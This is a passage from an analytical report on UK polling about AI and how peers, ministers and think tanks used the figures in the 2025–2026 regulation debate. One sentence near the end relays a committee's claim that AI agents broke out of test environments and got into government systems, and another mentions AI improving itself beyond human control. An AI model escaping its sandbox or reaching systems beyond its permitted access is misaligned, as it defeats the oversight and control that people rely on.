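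The wave-two report discusses the uncertainty about whether these harms were AI-generated, but does so under a heading about "high exposure to AI-generated harms". The press release drops the caveat and calls them "AI-related harm", and Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* opens by saying that most of the public have experienced one. It would be defensible to say that two-thirds of people report encountering online harms that may have been AI-generated.

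Men reported more exposure than women. The institute points out that women may be avoiding harm by posting and interacting less online, which would itself be a disadvantage.

### Where left and right differ

Sippy and colleagues used the wave-two data to compare people by political outlook. Members of the NatCen panel had already answered two standard sets of questions from the British Social Attitudes survey. One places people on a left–right scale, mainly through their views on economic inequality and redistribution. The other places them on a libertarian–authoritarian scale and covers topics such as obedience, tradition and punishment. The chapter compares the third of respondents at each end of each scale, so "left-wing" here means the most left-wing third, regardless of how they vote. The first five rows below are net benefit scores, and the last two are answers to the question about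 comfort.

| | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Cancer risk from a scan | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| More comfortable with laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
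| More comfortable with a government regulator's assurance | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

People on the left and right differ most over uses where the state is judging people, and hardly at all over cancer screening. They mostly agree about AI's potential benefits but differ in how much it worries them. For mental health chatbots, 36% of the left and 35% of the right saw a benefit, while 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned. On police facial recognition, 63% of the left feared false accusations, compared with 45% of the right. The left was also more worried about job losses for every use where the survey offered that option.

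These differences mostly remain after controlling for demographics, but the chapter calls the relationships fairly weak. The press release, NatCen's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), says attitudes are "strongly influenced" by political values. That description is fair for police facial recognition but too strong for most of the other uses.

The scale used to identify libertarians is about social order, so a person can score as libertarian while wanting heavy regulation of business. That would explain why libertarians were the group most likely to tick laws and regulations. It is also a reason to be cautious about the chapter's suggestion that libertarians like driverless cars because they value market competition and consumer choice.

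On regulation, large majorities on both the left and the right ticked the option for laws, which is notable in a country where the parties disagree about most economic regulation. The chapter's summary describes support as "equally high" on both sides, but the 6-point gap between them is statistically significant. The gap between libertarians and authoritarians is 10 points, as large as the widely reported rise between survey waves.

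With the other factors held constant, a household income above £1,500 a month also multiplied the odds of ticking laws by about 1.7, enough to take a group from 60% to 72%, and basic digital skills had a similar effect. The income result is odd if the question measures demand for protection, because people on low incomes see less net benefit in AI and are less comfortable with its decisions. They may doubt that a law would do much for them, or people with more money and confidence online may tick more boxes in general.

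## How the findings were used in UK policy debate

In Parliament, peers have quoted the institutes' polling to argue for an AI Bill, and ministers have replied without addressing the figures. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, has used the same surveys to argue for faster adoption of AI and against a single general AI law. These exchanges do not show that either survey changed a government decision. If anything, policy moved away from such a law while the figures were circulating.

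### What the institutes asked for

Alongside wave one, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute called for an independent regulator, routes of redress for people harmed by AI, and more openness about uses the public rarely notices. They could support the call for redress with the finding that 59% of people said appeals to a human would make them more comfortable, and the call for openness with the finding that only 19% had heard of AI in welfare decisions. The survey gave weaker support for a regulator. A regulator was the most popular choice to be responsible for safety, but only 41% chose it, and a government regulator's assurance came last among the things that would make people more comfortable.

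In its 2023 press release, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked companies and policymakers to understand and respond to the public's "nuanced attitudes", and did not criticise the government. In the March 2025 release for wave two, however, Octavia Field Reid said that the government's failure to legislate contrasted directly with public concern, and that the gap risked a backlash that would hold back adoption.

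Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but no bill had appeared by January 2025. That month Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand the use of AI, and said the UK would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". The institutes complained that the plan had no specific commitments on protecting the public, Computer Weekly reported.

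Wave two shows wide support for rules, but the delayed bill had little to do with most of the uses of AI in the survey. Six of the eight were applications such as police facial recognition, welfare assessment and driverless cars, while the bill was aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. It could have passed in full without giving welfare claimants any more protection.

The law on automated decisions was much closer to what people had been asked about. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, then going through Parliament, became law in June 2025. Before that, an organisation generally needed the person's explicit consent, a contract that required the decision, or specific legal authority to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. The Act lifted that restriction for most personal data but kept tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. People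 can still contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Both sides of the debate can cite wave two. The 63% who were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives would presumably dislike the change. But the Act keeps the right to appeal to a human, which 65% said would make them more comfortable. The survey had no question on whether a right of appeal afterwards makes up for having no human involved at the start, which is largely what the argument over the Act is about.

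Even members of the survey team emphasised different things. In the same press release, Helen Margetts of the Turing pointed to the Action Plan's promise to fund regulators, which she thought should foster public trust. She did not criticise the lack of legislation.

### The Tony Blair Institute's case for adoption

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), published six months later, treats low trust mainly as an obstacle to the spread of useful AI. Its main evidence is its own Ipsos survey of 3,727 UK adults, carried out between 30 May and 4 June 2025, in which 39% saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20% as more of an opportunity. It uses the Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys as additional evidence of what people want from particular applications and from government.

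| | Ada Lovelace Institute | Tony Blair Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Results it relies on | 72% more comfortable with laws; 88% for a power to stop harmful products; rising concern | Cancer screening rated far better than welfare assessment; greater comfort where there are safeguards |
| Main worry | People are exposed to harm without legal protection | Distrust will slow down beneficial uses |
| What it wants | Legislation | Visible benefits, real-world trials, training and stronger existing regulators |

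The two are closer than they appear in the table. The Tony Blair Institute also wants gaps in the law filled, and it calls the £10 million set aside for regulators' AI skills inadequate. It opposes a "big, all-encompassing" AI bill because it thinks copyright, public safety and other problems need separate treatment. Margetts worked on this paper too, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, which lists her as a guest author.

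The 72% figure does not settle whether the UK should have a single AI law. The option respondents chose referred to rules that "guide the use of all AI technologies", which sounds more like a general law than separate rules for each sector. But sector rules with no gaps between them would also fit that description, and few respondents can have been thinking about the difference.

The Tony Blair Institute makes some mistakes with the data. In one chart, it says that people would be more comfortable with "stricter" laws and regulations, but the survey option did not include the word "stricter". The added word makes the public sound keener on regulation, which hardly helps the institute's case. Another chart contrasts trust in cancer detection with doubts about welfare and work. It uses wave-one answers from 2022, although wave two was already out, and gives a base of 4,010 when only about 2,000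 people rated each of these uses.

The Tony Blair Institute's argument is weakest where it claims that using AI builds trust in it. In the Ipsos survey, 26% of people who used generative AI weekly at work saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who had not used it in the past year. The institute accepts that the relationship could run in either direction, but says it matters for adoption "regardless of causality". However, a policy of building trust through adoption depends on use causing trust. If optimists take up AI sooner, getting sceptics to use it may not change their views. The Tony Blair Institute itself notes that concern rose between the two Ada Lovelace and Turing waves, and infers that familiarity does not automatically bring acceptance.

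"How do people feel about AI?" usefully distinguishes between AI that people choose to use and AI that other organisations use on them. The distinction also helps in assessing Field Reid's warning of a backlash. Growing numbers of people can use chatbots and still object to software that assesses their benefit claims, so the rapid take-up of ChatGPT doesn't refute her warning. It does count against the broader claim that distrust stops adoption.

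### The 72% reaches the Lords

On 17 November 2025, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for AI legislation, told the House of Lords that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI "were it specifically regulated". He asked the minister for a cross-sector bill "right now" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

He quoted the percentage correctly and kept the wording about comfort, which many headlines did not. "Specifically regulated" slightly overstates the finding, because the survey option didn't specify new laws. The figure also doesn't support "right now", because nobody was asked about timing.

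Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, replied that the UK already regulates AI through a "context-specific approach" that lets regulators tailor rules to their sectors. She did not mention the survey, though its most consistent finding, that opinion depends on what the AI is for, could have supported her argument. People who welcome AI in cancer screening but worry about it in welfare decisions may well want different rules for the two.

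A few weeks later Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a Commons committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill". The Tony Blair Institute had advised this in September in nearly the same words. It may have influenced her wording, but the phrase is an obvious one, and ministers had been defending sector-by-sector regulation for some time. The similarity is not evidence that the survey findings had persuaded anyone.

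### "Great (public) expectations"

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its next poll, "Great (public) expectations", the day after Kendall's remarks, according to *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025). The institute polled a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025 and asked only about regulation.

Imogen Parker, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, sets out the poll's questions in an article for Global Government Forum. The poll found that 89% thought it important for AI to be regulated independently, and only 1% said it was "not at all" important. Wave two had asked about the government or independent regulators together, so the poll is better evidence of support for independent regulation in particular. It also found that 82% supported mandatory safety testing, which neither wave covered, and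 that 84% were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

In the same poll, 89% also wanted products proved safe before release, and 89% wanted a power to halt the use of AI found to cause harm. The figure is therefore ambiguous unless it is quoted with the question, and this has probably caused some confusion. CIR Magazine describes the 89% as support for a regulator with enforcement powers, whereas Parker reports independence and the various powers as separate items.

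### Does support survive a stated cost?

An obvious objection to most of these figures is that regulation is easy to endorse when it appears to have no downsides. Neither wave mentioned any downsides of laws, regulators or appeals. The late-2025 poll was better because several of its statements did.

Most respondents (89%) agreed that AI products should be proved safe before release "even if this slows things down", and almost three-quarters agreed that ethical or social objections can justify limits or bans on some uses of AI that would help the economy. These results suggest that support does not collapse as soon as a question mentions a downside. But the downsides are vague. Slower progress in general involves no loss that respondents can picture, while a year's delay to a better cancer scan might. It's also hard to disagree with waiting until something is proved safe, and people tend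 to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

A more demanding statement was that it is important to keep up with other countries on AI, even if that means lighter rules. According to figures later quoted in the Lords, 38% agreed and 48% disagreed. Respondents' tendency to agree with statements would have raised support for lighter rules, so this result is more convincing than the 89%.

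This result is also close to the 2024 poll from ITIF, a think tank generally wary of new AI rules, in which 43% favoured responsible development and 39% favoured staying at the technological frontier. The questions differ, so the close match is partly luck. Still, in both polls, when caution meant falling behind other countries, it led with the support of less than half the public, far short of nine in ten.

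*UK Compass*, published in June 2026 and based on polling from the previous December, found stronger support for caution. Its survey of 2,774 UK adults offered six choices between safety and economic opportunity, on subjects including independent oversight, copyright, child safety and access to NHS data. Safety was the more popular choice in all six. Economic opportunity is abstract compared with a child's safety, so this result is weaker evidence of support for caution than it seems. Together, these polls suggest that the public leans towards regulation even if it has drawbacks, and that the size of the majority depends heavily on which drawback the question mentions.

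### Citations in 2026

By the time the Lords debated the subject again on 4 June 2026, speakers were mostly citing the newer poll instead of wave two. In the debate, covered in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, Lord Holmes quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers and the 48% who rejected lighter rules, and asked for a cross-sector law. Citing the 48% was unusually fair for an advocate, because it supports his case much less strongly than the 89%.

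Lord Harper, a Conservative, wanted a middle option, a short law requiring existing regulators to follow common principles without creating a new AI regulator. The 72% finding is as compatible with his plan as with a comprehensive bill.

The minister defended regulation "at the point of use", by bodies that understand their own sectors. Asked why the government had dropped its earlier commitment to legislate, she gave the same answer and did not discuss public opinion. Lord Holmes then asked what happens in an area with no competent regulator. She replied that consistency is not always the first priority, which did not really answer his question. Benefits are one of the areas Lord Holmes named, and the survey found that people were more worried about AI in welfare decisions than in cancer screening.

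On 16 July, Lord Clement-Jones told the House that "nine in 10 of the British public clearly want" mandatory standards for AI, according to the Westminster Brief transcript. The nearest figure in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll is the 82% for mandatory safety testing. He may have meant the 89% figure, but that was about independent regulation. The minister repeated the case for context-specific rules.

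Two parliamentary committees have since pressed for more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for an AI Bill and a single regulator. A UK Parliament transcript shows that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had wanted a regulator since 2023, gave oral evidence to the inquiry. That doesn't mean the institute's surveys influenced the outcome, because the committee's central argument, that existing law fails to protect people's rights, does not depend on the polls.

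In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) combined themes from both institutes. It argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that the UK lacks important safeguards, including a power to stop dangerous systems. In wave two, 88% of respondents thought a similar power was important. The committee says that recent incidents, including AI agents breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems, have damaged trust.

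### The law at the end of 2026

The UK still has no general AI law and no date for one. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Andy Burnham, now prime minister, told senior MPs that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027. Data protection, equality, consumer and sector-specific laws still apply.

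The nearest thing to new AI regulation is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. This would provide some of the oversight that wave-two respondents favoured, but security is the more likely motive. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office presents the bill as protection against cyber attacks and separately warns that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human control.

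### How dated the 2024 figures are

Wave two is now two years old, and some of its figures are more out of date than others. Chatbot use has changed most. King's College London put it at 72% in March 2026, compared with 40% in wave two, and the two surveys' questions differ too little to explain the gap.

General attitudes seem to have moved more slowly. In the King's polling, the share who see more risks than benefits rose by only four points between October 2023 and June 2026. This is some reason to think wave two's broad findings still hold, though a question about AI in general can miss large shifts in attitudes to a single use.

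A shift in attitudes seems most likely on welfare. In November 2026 Burnham said that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, appeared to have been enabled by AI tools. In wave two, a third of people thought that using AI in welfare decisions would make personal information less safe. That figure could be much higher now, so it would be unwise to quote it as current.
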